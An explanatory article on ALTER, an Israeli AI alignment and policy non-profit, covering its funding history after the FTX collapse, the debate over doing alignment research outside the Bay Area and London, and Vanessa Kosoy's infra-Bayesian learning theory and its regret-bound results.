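# ALTER: an Israeli organisation for AI alignment theory and policy

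## What ALTER is and how it has been funded

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what people want, even if they come to outperform the people supervising them. Most researchers in the field run experiments on existing models. A smaller group works on theory, trying to define mathematically what a learning agent is and then to prove that an agent meeting certain specifications will behave safely. Many of the field's researchers, funders and laboratories are in the San Francisco Bay Area and London.

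The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) is a small non-profit in Israel that has paid for some of this theoretical work, although by mid-2026 its main work was AI policy. David Manheim, its director, started setting it up in 2021 and announced it in June 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), the discussion site of a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. ALTER is an *amutah*, an Israeli non-profit association, and Manheim wrote at the launch that it was still working through a "byzantine mess of regulations". He said its purpose was to build up academic and policy work in Israel on preventing catastrophic and existential risks, meaning global disasters up to human extinction. Its remit was always wider than AI, and within months it was also working on biosecurity and on a campaign to have Israel add iodine to its table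 salt.

ALTER has had a tiny staff. In 2022 it hired Naham Shapiro to run operations and Vadim Weinstein, a mathematician, to work with the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy. Kosoy's "learning-theoretic agenda" aims at a mathematical theory of learning agents that could be used to prove safety guarantees. In 2023 Manheim became full-time director of research and policy, and ALTER supported two fellows, Ram Rachum (cooperation among AI agents) and Rona Tobolsky (policy).

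According to ALTER, its board had eight members by December 2023: Kosoy, Joshua Fox, Edo Arad, Gidi Kadosh, Daniel Aronovich, Ezra Hausdorff and two new members, Yonatan Cale and Shahar Avin. Kosoy therefore sat on the board of an organisation that was raising money for her own research. That is common enough in groups this small, but it meant the board was not a fully independent check on that research.

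### Start-up grants and the FTX collapse

ALTER's first money came from EA Funds, a set of grant-making funds within the effective altruism movement. The EA Infrastructure Fund covered start-up costs. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Manheim a grant for six months of salary and further costs, and he put that money into the organisation.

Much larger grants followed in 2022. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave ALTER a grant meant to cover most of its operations, policy work and conferences for 18 months. A second Future Fund grant paid for the mathematician. According to the EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*, a topic page that users can edit, the Future Fund's money came to $320,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants funded mostly by the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, lists $400,000 of general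 support for ALTER for the first half of 2022. Manheim expected the combined funding to last through 2024 and possibly longer.

FTX went bankrupt that November. Because ALTER had taken FTX money, its bank barred it from receiving funds from international organisations. Most of its funders were abroad, so it could not receive grants it had already won, and for a while it considered borrowing from EA Israel, the national effective altruism group. ALTER stopped using the FTX money and held it in a separate account, partly in case the bankruptcy process offered a way to repay the people FTX had defrauded. Even counting the blocked grants, its reserves would now last until the end of 2023 instead of the end of 2024.

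ALTER (2023) reported that the banking trouble was "largely resolved" by June 2023. Money from a donor lottery had been promised to replace the FTX funds for a researcher working on Kosoy's agenda. In a donor lottery, donors pool their money and a random draw picks one of them to decide where it goes.

Later that year ALTER settled with the FTX debtors, the companies in bankruptcy, and returned everything unspent. The settlement excluded roughly a third of the initial grant, which ALTER had spent or committed before the collapse. If that grant was $320,000, ALTER used about $107,000 and returned about $213,000, though the split would differ if the $320,000 includes the separate grant for the mathematician.

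### The 2023 award

ALTER's next big award, $339,900 in the second half of 2023, helped its general budget less than it appeared to. ALTER reports that $316,900 came from Lightspeed Grants, a grant programme for which Tallinn was the largest funder, and $23,000 from SFF. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed both amounts under Lightspeed, as a first and second tranche, but SFF's running list of grants records the $23,000 as SFF's own. The total is the same either way, and Tallinn was the source of both parts.

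More importantly, Lightspeed's money was restricted to learning theory, while SFF's was for general expenses first. SFF's reviewers set their amounts after Lightspeed's and aimed at a combined total for each applicant, to avoid giving anyone too much. The Lightspeed grant therefore counted against whatever SFF might otherwise have given for salaries and administration, and the top-up was $23,000. In December 2023 ALTER thought it had enough cash to run core operations to the end of 2024, but it was still working out what each grant could be spent on, and it had nothing for new projects outside learning theory. By May 2024 ALTER was saying that its core work for the year was not fully funded.

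### Contract income, and why it could pay for lobbying

A contract with RAND, the American policy research organisation, filled the funding gap. As part of his job at ALTER, Manheim began consulting for RAND in 2024 on biological risks and how AI might add to them. A second contract, from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), supported Kosoy's research.

ALTER sought contract income partly because a charity can spend it more freely than grants. Grants are given for a particular purpose and carry the funder's conditions. American charities in particular work under legal limits on lobbying and tend to pass those limits on to the groups they fund. A contract fee is payment for work, so once the work is done, the charity can spend whatever is left after costs on anything its own rules and the law allow. ALTER used this freedom to work with a political lobbyist on the salt campaign.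 This work cost little, but the conditions on ALTER's grants had made it hard to pay for.

The drawback was that ALTER depended on two clients, RAND and ARIA. At the end of 2024 it described its reserves as minimal. Work for the two clients covered most of ALTER's budget through September 2025 and made up almost all of the income it expected that year, but ALTER did not know whether either contract would run past October.

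ALTER had hoped the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) would provide the rest. SFF gave it a small "speculation grant" but nothing in the main round, where one reviewer objected that Israel was not a priority country. ALTER is not among the grantees in SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). According to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, about 20 volunteers each have a budget for speculation grants, which they can make on their own judgement ahead of the slower main process.

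### Funding since 2025

By July 2025, ALTER had announced a year of funding from Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety work, and from two of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) speculation grantors. ALTER gave no amounts, but SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $82,000 for it, made up of a $60,000 speculation grant and a $22,000 matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if outside donors also give.

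All $82,000 came from SFF's "Freedom Track", one of three review panels that year. The other two panels recommended no money for ALTER, and neither did a simulated reviewer that SFF built by averaging everyone's scores. SFF has said that it designs its process to favour projects that at least one reviewer is excited about, and ALTER seems to have been one of them.

ALTER said the new grants were for AI policy only, whereas SFF's announcement gives their purpose as "general support". Presumably the individual grantors had their own understanding of how the money would be used. In practice, the contracts remained ALTER's source of unrestricted money.

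At the end of 2025, ALTER had enough money for its basic work through most of 2026 and was looking for donors to unlock the SFF match (ALTER, 2025). By mid-2026, it had tentative funding to the end of 2028, subject to final agreement on new grants for its base budget. The main sources were Coefficient Giving ("cG", called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) and more matching grants from SFF's speculation grantors. This funding did not cover the extra staff ALTER wanted for work on international AI policy and AI-related biological risk.

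The RAND work had ended by then. It is unclear what will replace it as money ALTER can spend freely, on lobbying for instance.

SFF has since finished its 2026 main round, which came to $63.64 million. As of November 2026, its list of grants has no 2026 entry for ALTER or Kosoy's research group. This could still be consistent with ALTER's account, because the list can lag behind SFF's decisions and ALTER was counting more on speculation grants than on the main round.

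The funding totals on the EA Forum topic page include grants from 2023, although the page dates them "as of July 2022". Its $423,000 from SFF combines $400,000 from 2022 with $23,000 from 2023, and its $316,900 from Lightspeed is also a 2023 grant. An earlier version of the page listed only the $400,000 from SFF, $320,000 from the Future Fund and "over $80,000" from EA Funds. Someone evidently updated the figures without changing the date.

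The SFF and Lightspeed figures match SFF's records. The Future Fund figure and the current EA Funds figure, "over $150,000", come only from the topic page. These grants total about $1.2 million up to the end of 2023, or about $1 million after the FTX refund. Close to a third of that $1 million was for learning theory alone.

| Period | Source | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | EA Funds | Over $150,000 | Start-up costs, Manheim's first salary |
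| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $320,000 | Operations and a researcher; most of it returned |
| 2022 | SFF | $400,000 | General support |
| 2023 | Lightspeed Grants | $316,900 | Learning theory |
| 2023 | SFF | $23,000 | General expenses, then learning theory |
| 2024–26 | RAND contract | No public figure | Biosecurity research; surplus unrestricted |
| From 2024 | ARIA subcontract | No public figure | Kosoy's employment, a little of Manheim's time |
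| 2025 | Open Philanthropy | No figure from ALTER | AI policy |
| 2025 | SFF | $60,000, plus up to $22,000 in matching | AI policy, by ALTER's account |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving, SFF matching | No figure from ALTER | Base budget, tentatively to the end of 2028 |

### How Kosoy's group became separate

Kosoy already had a research agenda when ALTER launched, and ALTER's role was to hire researchers to work on it. That effort moved out of ALTER in stages, beginning in late 2023 with a new programme in the United States to pay for learning-theoretic research outside Israel. The programme was set up under AshGro, a fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that manages the money, signs the contracts and employs the staff for a project with no legal entity of its own, while the project's leaders decide on the work. The programme took over the money for an additional researcher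 and hired Gergely Szűcs. A sponsor with an American bank account would also have spared the project ALTER's troubles with Israeli banks, although ALTER did not give that as a reason for the move.

In May 2024 ALTER called this programme "ALTER-US", a sister project, and was already separating it further. Alex Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, had joined Szűcs there. ARIA later funded work through a contract with AshGro, which subcontracted part of it to ALTER. Although ALTER was only the subcontractor, it employed Kosoy, who was principal investigator for the whole project and also ran the American team. ALTER paid for a small share of Manheim's time for management as well.

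A good part of ALTER's ARIA income must have gone to Kosoy's salary. ALTER reported that contracts made up almost all of its 2025 income, but it had discretion over less of that money than this suggests.

By July 2025 ALTER was describing Kosoy's team as a separate organisation, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), though ALTER still helped with its administration. Szűcs left at about the same time. CORAL was also raising its own money. In 2025 SFF recommended $140,000 for CORAL, paid through AshGro, compared with the $82,000 for ALTER. CORAL's support came from two of the three panels and the simulated average reviewer.

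The best source on its budget is *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund. She put spending over the previous year at about $400,000 for a team of two, herself and Appel. The money came from ARIA, the donor lottery, SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment organisation in Berkeley. The last two gave their grants to Kosoy personally, so the figure covers more than the group's own income. She asked for roughly a year's costs for a third researcher, but the appeal raised nothing.

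CORAL's existing work had more secure funding. In mid-2026 it was funded until about the end of 2027 by Open Philanthropy and two British public bodies, ARIA and the AI Security Institute. By then ALTER called the work "substantively separate" from its own, though Kosoy's salary still went through ALTER.

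## The arguments for and against doing alignment research outside the Bay Area and London

ALTER's location bears on a question that people in the field have argued about for years, whether someone who wants to work on AI safety should move to where most of the others are. They have argued mostly on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, a discussion site where a lot of alignment research first appears, and much of the argument rests on personal experience. Economists have far better data on the same question, but from other fields.

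### Where the researchers and the money are

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy. The non-technical figure may be too high, because it includes 25 people at a research centre that, according to a commenter who works there, covers a much broader range of subjects.

Job adverts give a rough idea of where people in the field work. A commenter on the LessWrong question *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF* counted the AI safety and policy roles listed by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Of 112 roles, 61 were in San Francisco, 16 were in London, and the other 35 were remote or elsewhere. The count is at least two years old, and it misses people who already had jobs outside the two cities.

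AI safety funding has grown quickly. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder's commitments to technical safety, security and field building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and should pass $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders that together expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, though this counts some money twice because funders also give to each other. Neither source breaks the funding down by location.

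### The case for working elsewhere

The most common argument for working elsewhere is that some people cannot move. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, a LessWrong post, points out that mid-career professionals "often cannot uproot their life" as a recent graduate can, however convinced they are that the work matters. Some of them have good ideas for new organisations but nowhere to start them. The post calls for shared offices in more of the cities that already have many technical workers, to house new organisations, independent researchers and people working remotely for employers elsewhere.

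The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared research office that opened in September 2023, made the same argument for London. It was set up partly for the city's many engineers and researchers who were "reluctant or unable to relocate to the Bay Area" because of visas, partners, family or culture. But London had advantages that few other cities could match. LISA described it as the only city outside the Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices, and British policy-makers were within half an hour's travel.

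This argument matters more if the field is short of people than if it is short of money. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If people are scarcer than money, losing an able mathematician who will not leave Haifa is worse for the field than having to pay for a desk there.

A local organisation may also reach universities and governments that outsiders would struggle to reach. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", and the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compares their suspicion to the way people feel about religious recruiters. Academics would presumably be more receptive to a local colleague than to a visitor from Berkeley. At least one large funder, the Astralis Foundation, has put money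 into local capacity. According to Manifund, it concentrates on Asia and Europe and has funded a safety hub in Singapore.

ALTER's reasoning is closest to this argument about local institutions. Neither Manheim nor Kosoy seems to have argued publicly that alignment research in general goes better away from the main centres. ALTER's aim at launch was narrower, covering academic and policy work in Israel and links to researchers abroad. Someone could support that aim and still think most alignment researchers should live in Berkeley.

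*Most EAs should probably not be living in high cost-of-living areas*, a post on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, makes the argument from cost. The writer lives in Sheffield, in the north of England, where they bought a one-bedroom flat for £70,000, and estimates that housing in London costs three to six times as much. The main benefit of lower costs is that people with savings can take more risks, such as founding an organisation that might fail. One commenter moved to Paraguay, saved 80 to 90% of their earnings and used consulting profits to start an organisation called Sentinel. The argument is weaker for Israel, which is expensive.

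Distance might also protect researchers from the influence of AI companies and a single social circle. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* warns of "excessive groupthink" if too much of the field lives in one place, and cites the different priorities of the British and Bay Area communities as a sign that some distance improves debate. The Sheffield writer also thinks groupthink is more common in the biggest hubs, but calls the evidence anecdotal. Nobody on either side offers a measurement.

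Researchers can also be independent without working far from the main hubs. LISA wanted to house many competing research agendas at a single site in London because it thought the field had no settled framework and its most useful agendas might not exist yet. Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco, has considered trying to build an "independent counterweight to labs" a few miles from the labs' offices.

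### The case for the main centres

The main argument against working elsewhere is the loss of informal contact. A commenter on the Sheffield post, who moved home to Melbourne after four years in London, suspects "a large drop in impact". The commenter says that conferences once or twice a year have not replaced everyday conversation, and that the time difference makes meetings hard to arrange.

*Location Discussion Takeaways*, an older LessWrong post, notes that its writer and Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, had each worked at four different organisations in the Bay Area community, which would not be possible in a city with only one. Habryka also thought it very unlikely that he would have relaunched LessWrong without knowing one of his collaborators socially. Another old post, *The SF Bay Area*, includes the claim that moving there is "one of the best things a person can do" about existential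 risk.

People who work alone also miss out on mentors and criticism. LISA says in its announcement that researchers working alone are less productive, and recommends mostly supporting those who already have mentors or collaborators. It gives no data, but the practical examples of finding a co-founder or getting ten minutes with someone who will criticise your latest idea are believable. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, describes finding extra facilitators at the last minute for workshops with the British government.

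LISA collected those testimonials itself, so where organisations choose to move is better evidence. BlueDot began as reading groups in Cambridge, moved to London in 2023 and moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026, according to BlueDot Impact's own history. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also opened an office in San Francisco, and its *Announcing our San Francisco office* gives the reasons as hiring, work with its American counterpart and contact with other researchers. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was considering offices very close to the major labs, according to Mox.

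All three have unusually strong reasons to be near the labs, because they test the labs' models or train people who might work there. A mathematician proving theorems about idealised agents needs much less from the labs.

Another reason to be in the Bay Area or London is to be close to funders. Of the 13 funders in Manifund's bulletin, only six take general applications, and those six expected to give about $142 million in 2026, less than a tenth of the total for all 13. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of that total. It runs open calls on particular topics but usually finds its grantees through its own research. Twelve days after first speaking to the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. An unknown mathematician abroad would find it harder to get a first conversation,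 especially as Coefficient Giving says its staff's time is the main limit on what it can do.

Formal rules are less of an obstacle. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance had no geographic restrictions, though charities outside the United States might face extra checks. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin has no geographic focus. But Mercor's fund accepts only applicants in the United States or Britain, and the Foresight Institute, in its latest call, strongly preferred people who would work in person at its San Francisco or Berlin hubs.

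Even supporters of new hubs admit that they are hard to start. Nobody wants to open an office in a city without safety researchers, who have little reason to gather there until an office exists. *AI Safety Hub Free Agency* proposes sending an experienced organiser to each new city for three to six months, who would then advise remotely. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* also concedes that new hubs could do net harm by keeping people away from the places where they would achieve the most.

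### What studies of location have found

*The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) followed 109,846 American inventors over time. The ten largest clusters in each field held 69% of inventors in computer science, 77% in semiconductors and 59% in biology. When inventors moved to a city with a large cluster in their own field, they produced more and better patents.

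Comparisons like this can mislead because people often move when their careers are already taking off. Moretti also looked at inventors whose cluster declined. Kodak, the film company, anchored the technology cluster in Rochester, New York, and shrank badly between 1996 and 2007. Route Fifty's *Why U.S. Tech Inventors Are So Highly Clustered* (2019) reports that Rochester inventors who did not work for Kodak lost an estimated 20 to 32% of their productivity as a result.

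In an earlier version of the paper, Moretti (2019) estimated what would happen if every American city had the same number of inventors in each field. Inventors in small clusters would become more productive and those in large clusters less so, and the country would produce about 11% fewer patents a year.

*Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) studies how teams work when their members live in different cities, using about 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020. It measures breakthroughs by "disruption". A paper counts as disruptive if later work tends to cite it without also citing the papers it built on.

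The chance that a paper was disruptive fell from 28% for teams in a single city to 22% for teams spread over more than 600 km. Most of that gap reflected differences in who was on the teams and what they studied. Adjusting for field, period, team size, the individual authors and several other factors reduced it to a drop from 20.4% to 19.5%. Papers by distant teams also received more citations on average.

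They found a bigger difference in who came up with the ideas. Based on statements of each author's contribution from 89,575 papers, the same scientists helped to conceive the research 63% of the time when their team was in one city, and 51% when it was not. Junior researchers seem to lose the most. In remote teams, two equally cited authors had a 33% chance of conceiving the research together, which fell to 23% when one had ten thousand times as many citations as the other. In single-city teams, the citation gap made almost no difference.

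Both studies support working near collaborators, but only Moretti's supports working in big centres. Lin and colleagues would count three people sharing an office in Haifa as an onsite team, just like three people in Berkeley. Their results weakly suggest that smaller places do well. In 76% of cities, single-city teams scored above the overall average for disruption, but those cities held only 58% of such teams, so they tended to have fewer teams than the other cities. Their warning applies more to a group split between countries, as Kosoy's is, and the disadvantage is small after adjustment.

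Moretti's numbers are hard to apply to alignment. His clusters consist of inventors in the same field, and the biggest ones support many competing employers. Alignment had only about a thousand full-time people worldwide in 2025, and mathematical theory is a small part of it. Berkeley may have hundreds of safety researchers but only a handful who could check one of Kosoy's proofs. Moretti also measures output in patents, which are a poor proxy for theorems. A larger community probably helps, but nobody knows how much.

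### What SFF's reviewers told ALTER

ALTER encountered a version of this argument at the end of 2024, when SFF turned it down in the main round. ALTER's yearly update summarises the feedback without quoting it, so some nuance may be missing. The general message was that the round was oversubscribed. One reviewer also said that Israel was not a priority country, and another said that organisations with several priorities were harder to evaluate.

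ALTER called the comment about Israel "a slight misapprehension". It replied that its policy work was "almost exclusively international" and that only its talent development was mainly domestic. It called the comment about generalists "unfortunate" but did not rebut it.

The reply is fair, but it weakens the case for being in Israel. Manheim can contribute to American or international standards from almost anywhere, and Washington or Brussels would often be more convenient. Only the work of developing Israeli talent has to happen in Israel, and the reviewer's objection still applies to that work.

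Generalists are hard to judge anywhere, though distance probably makes it harder. A small organisation far from the Bay Area and London tends to take on several jobs because nobody nearby is doing them. Reviewers then have to assess all of those jobs, often without knowing the people involved.

### Where the two sides disagree

Much depends on whether theorists need daily contact with each other. Mathematicians can work without access to the labs or much computing power, and a written proof is as useful in Israel as in Berkeley. But a large part of alignment theory is finding the right definitions, and Lin and colleagues found that the sharpest drop in remote teams came at the stage of conceiving research. One close collaborator in the same building might help more than hundreds of safety researchers in the same city who work on something else.

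Supporters of new hubs expect many people with no local option to stay in ordinary technology or academic jobs. Sceptics expect some of the best to move, and worry that a local office would hold them back. A local office could also help them leave sooner. LISA, for example, counts it as a success when Anthropic or Google DeepMind hires one of its residents. Such hires may be good for the field, but a small city could keep training people and losing them.

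A local organisation's influence depends on the institutions around it. London is home to the UK government, which hosted the first international AI safety summit and founded its own safety institute. ALTER attended Israeli parliamentary committee meetings on AI, and by the end of 2024 it had concluded that Israeli regulation was unlikely to have much direct impact. Universities may be a better target, since a professor who takes up alignment can supervise students for decades.

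A small organisation far from the main hubs may also struggle to survive. A community that relies on one employer or one prominent researcher is vulnerable, as Rochester was when Kodak declined. In Berkeley, someone whose organisation closes can look for work at several others nearby.

Changes in funding have made it somewhat easier for organisations outside these hubs to survive. According to Manifund, SFF now has around 40 speculation grantors, each with roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to give. Their combined budget is about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began. One enthusiastic grantor can therefore keep an organisation going even if other reviewers think it is in the wrong country. A speculation grant is a weak sign of wider support, though, because over 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received one.

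## Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda and what ALTER's support produced

Kosoy published the first version of her agenda in 2018, three years before Manheim started setting up ALTER. The agents in her theory, which include people, learn sophisticated models of the world and use them to plan towards goals. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she compares the theory she hopes for to cryptography. A security proof will not stop someone from using their birthday as a password, but it reduces the problem to checking that the proof's assumptions hold in practice. She does not think experiments alone can do this, because without a theory it is hard to know whether their results will apply to larger systems or new designs.

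### Why the usual guarantees fail

Learning theory already offers many guarantees, typically limits on a learner's regret, which is how much less reward it gets than it could have if it had known how its environment works from the start. Most assume that one of the learner's hypotheses describes its environment exactly, an assumption called realizability. This is reasonable for a board game, but the physical world is too complex for any machine inside it to hold an exact description.

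Other agents make the problem worse. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while Bob simulates Alice, neither simulation ever ends. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe a related difficulty in games. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may itself fall outside it. If Alice uses such a strategy, Bob's assumption about her is false. Finding a broad, natural class that avoids this is the "grain of truth" problem, which is still open. One proposed solution gives every agent the same idealised "reflective oracle", but Kosoy objects that this amounts to coordinating the agents' designs in advance.

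The usual fallback is agnostic learning, which assumes nothing about the environment and guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as the best strategy in a given set. This works for some prediction problems, but in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and collecting rewards, it usually requires an impractical amount of data.

### Infra-Bayesianism and robust bandits

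Kosoy and Appel began publishing their own answer, infra-Bayesianism, in 2020. An ordinary hypothesis gives one probability distribution over what will happen, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can give a set of distributions, with no probabilities attached to the members of the set. The agent chooses the option whose worst expected result within the set is best.

This lets an agent learn the predictable parts of the world without assuming it knows the rest. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of the robot's movements and the objects it handles, but not of the people around it, who may react to what it did earlier.

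The simplest version of the theory is the robust bandit. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and must learn which ones give good rewards. Kosoy's master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), extended this to hypotheses that assign each arm a convex set of distributions over outcomes, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set.

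The learner knows the class of possible hypotheses and the reward for each outcome, but not which hypothesis is true. In each round it picks an arm, and an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that arm. The learner then sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and collects the reward. The adversary's choices can change from round to round and depend on everything that has happened so far.

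An arm's worst-case value is the lowest expected reward the adversary can impose on it. If V* is the highest worst-case value of any arm under the true hypothesis, then over T rounds:

Regret = T × V* − expected total reward

Suppose the true hypothesis gives arm A a mean reward of 0.5 and allows arm B's mean to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. The worst-case means are 0.5 and 0.3, so V* is 0.5 and the benchmark over 100 rounds is 50. A learner that always plays B can expect 30 if the adversary always chooses 0.3, which is a regret of 20, or 90 if the adversary always chooses 0.9, which is a regret of minus 40. Always playing A gives zero regret in both cases, though in the second it earns 40 fewer points than B would.

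This standard becomes more demanding when the learner has more specific hypotheses. Suppose B's mean is 0.9 every time, and the class also contains the hypothesis that it is exactly 0.9. Both hypotheses are then true, and the second raises the benchmark to 90. A learner with low regret under every hypothesis in the class would have to get close to 90 over a long enough run.

The framework weakens the realizability assumption but does not remove it. At least one of the learner's hypotheses must still be true, but that hypothesis can leave most of the world undescribed.

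### What Kosoy and her collaborators have proved

Most of the results concern how fast regret grows with the number of rounds, T. If regret grows in proportion to T, the average regret per round stays the same. If it grows with the square root of T, the average shrinks towards zero. Ignoring constants, total regret in the second case would be 100 after 10,000 rounds (0.01 per round) and 1,000 after a million (0.001 per round).

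In her thesis, a version of which appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025, Kosoy proves a square-root bound for a large class of robust bandits with a linear structure. Her algorithm builds on a standard method called "optimism in the face of uncertainty". Roughly, the learner is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but pessimistic about what the adversary will do under that hypothesis. If the optimism is mistaken, the disappointing outcomes help rule the hypothesis out.

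Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to decisions with richer feedback, including reinforcement learning over repeated episodes, in a paper for the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT). They adapted the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much a learner may have to lose while its choices still fail to tell the hypotheses apart. Their upper and lower bounds on regret differ but are close enough to identify which classes of hypotheses allow regret to grow as a power of T with an exponent below one. Their algorithm estimates what the environment will do by imitating a prediction market.

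In one test case, a world with a limited number of states, Appel and Kosoy improved the bound on regret from T to the power of two-thirds to the square root of T, where T is now the number of episodes. Over a million episodes, ignoring everything else in the formulas, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000. The new bound grows faster with the number of states, so it is better only over enough episodes. It also doesn't cover computing time, and the algorithm behind it is not efficient.

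Kosoy and Pathak addressed computing time in October 2026. They found a special case in which a learner can achieve square-root regret, up to logarithmic factors, in polynomial time, so the computation grows manageably with the size of the problem. In this case, the possible arms and outcomes each fill a ball, and every hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the chosen arm to the average outcome.

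Their learner keeps an ellipsoid representing the combinations of arm and average outcome found possible so far. It picks the arm with the best worst case, with a penalty for outcomes far outside the ellipsoid, and plays it until the average outcome no longer fits the ellipsoid. Then it enlarges the ellipsoid and picks again. Each enlargement is substantial, so their number grows only with the logarithm of T. Between enlargements, the learner earns close to the benchmark.

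Kosoy and Pathak's first version used blocks of fixed length and gave regret of about T to the power of two-thirds. They credit OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with using their notes to improve this to the square root of T.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means no fast algorithm exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Two such changes are letting the outcomes fill a simplex (the natural shape when each outcome is one event from a finite list) and letting the arms fill a general polytope (a shape with flat faces). In these cases, even a learner that already knows the true hypothesis cannot quickly find the best arm. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a case where finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard. The result therefore proves that efficient robust learning is possible in a rather narrow setting.

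*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), a paper for COLT 2026, applied the same idea to prediction, without rewards or probabilities. One example is a car with predictable mechanics and an unpredictable driver. The learner predicts a set of possible next positions, and the prediction is correct if the set includes the actual position and none that the true hypothesis rules out. The second condition stops the learner from predicting that anything might happen.

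Kosoy proved that, for every class of hypotheses, the number of mistakes stays bounded, grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, or grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In classical online learning, only the first and last of these occur. Here too, the proof covers only the realizable case, in which one of the hypotheses is true.

### A first implementation

In May 2026 a separate group working through SPAR, a mentored research programme, put some of the theory into code. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent for simple problems in which the state doesn't change. The group describes the agent as the first proof of concept.

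Aryal and colleagues' first test of worst-case reasoning resembles the example with arms A and B. One arm pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm because 0.4 is the better guarantee, even if the first arm keeps paying more, since an adversary might be using those payments to lure it. It beat Bayesian agents that each started out certain of one extreme case. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that considered all the allowed values equally likely would also have picked the second arm.

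Newcomb's problem tests whether the agent can handle a world that responds to its policy. A predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a visible $1 behind. The agent correctly took only the closed box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate, and took both boxes when the predictor was less accurate. The agent had a full description of the problem, so it did not have to learn anything.

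In the most informative experiment, one of two arms gave an average reward of 0.7 and the other 0.3, but in "risky" worlds the first arm also had a small chance of triggering a trap, a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned a probability to being in a risky world, in some cases a badly wrong one, while the infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability at all.

| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
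|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian expecting 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian expecting 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian expecting 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Regret here is relative to the best policy for someone who knows the true world, a stricter standard than Kosoy's. The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a Bayesian with accurate expectations and far better than one with terrible expectations. In mostly safe worlds, its caution made it lose about as much as it would have by choosing the worse arm almost every time. Its regret also grows in proportion to time, so the experiments do not reproduce the square-root results.

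### How far this is from an alignment protocol

Kosoy's most developed proposal for using the theory is Physicalist Superimitation, a hypothetical protocol for an AI that would reliably learn its user's values and act on them. It relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory in which hypotheses describe the physical world, not just what the agent observes.

The robust bandit papers are far from this. In a robust bandit, the learner knows the reward function from the start, whereas a value-learning AI would have to learn what its user wants. A bandit also has no irreversible actions, which Kosoy calls traps. Conventional regret bounds fail when a single wrong move can do permanent harm, and many of the harms people fear from advanced AI are permanent. The agenda also needs an account of goals about things the agent cannot observe, and of how to recognise an agent and its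 goals from the outside.

In 2023 Kosoy wrote that "in absolute terms we still have most of the work in front of us", though she was fairly optimistic that the agenda would eventually lead to a solution. She and Pathak call their 2026 paper a small step.

The main objection is therefore that the theory will arrive too late. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of Kosoy's funders, moved from mathematical research to public outreach and policy because it thought there was no time left to develop such a theory. Kosoy replied in an interview with Will Petillo that successful regulation would only provide more time, and that theory was the most important use of that time. She also expected dangerous AI to be several decades away.

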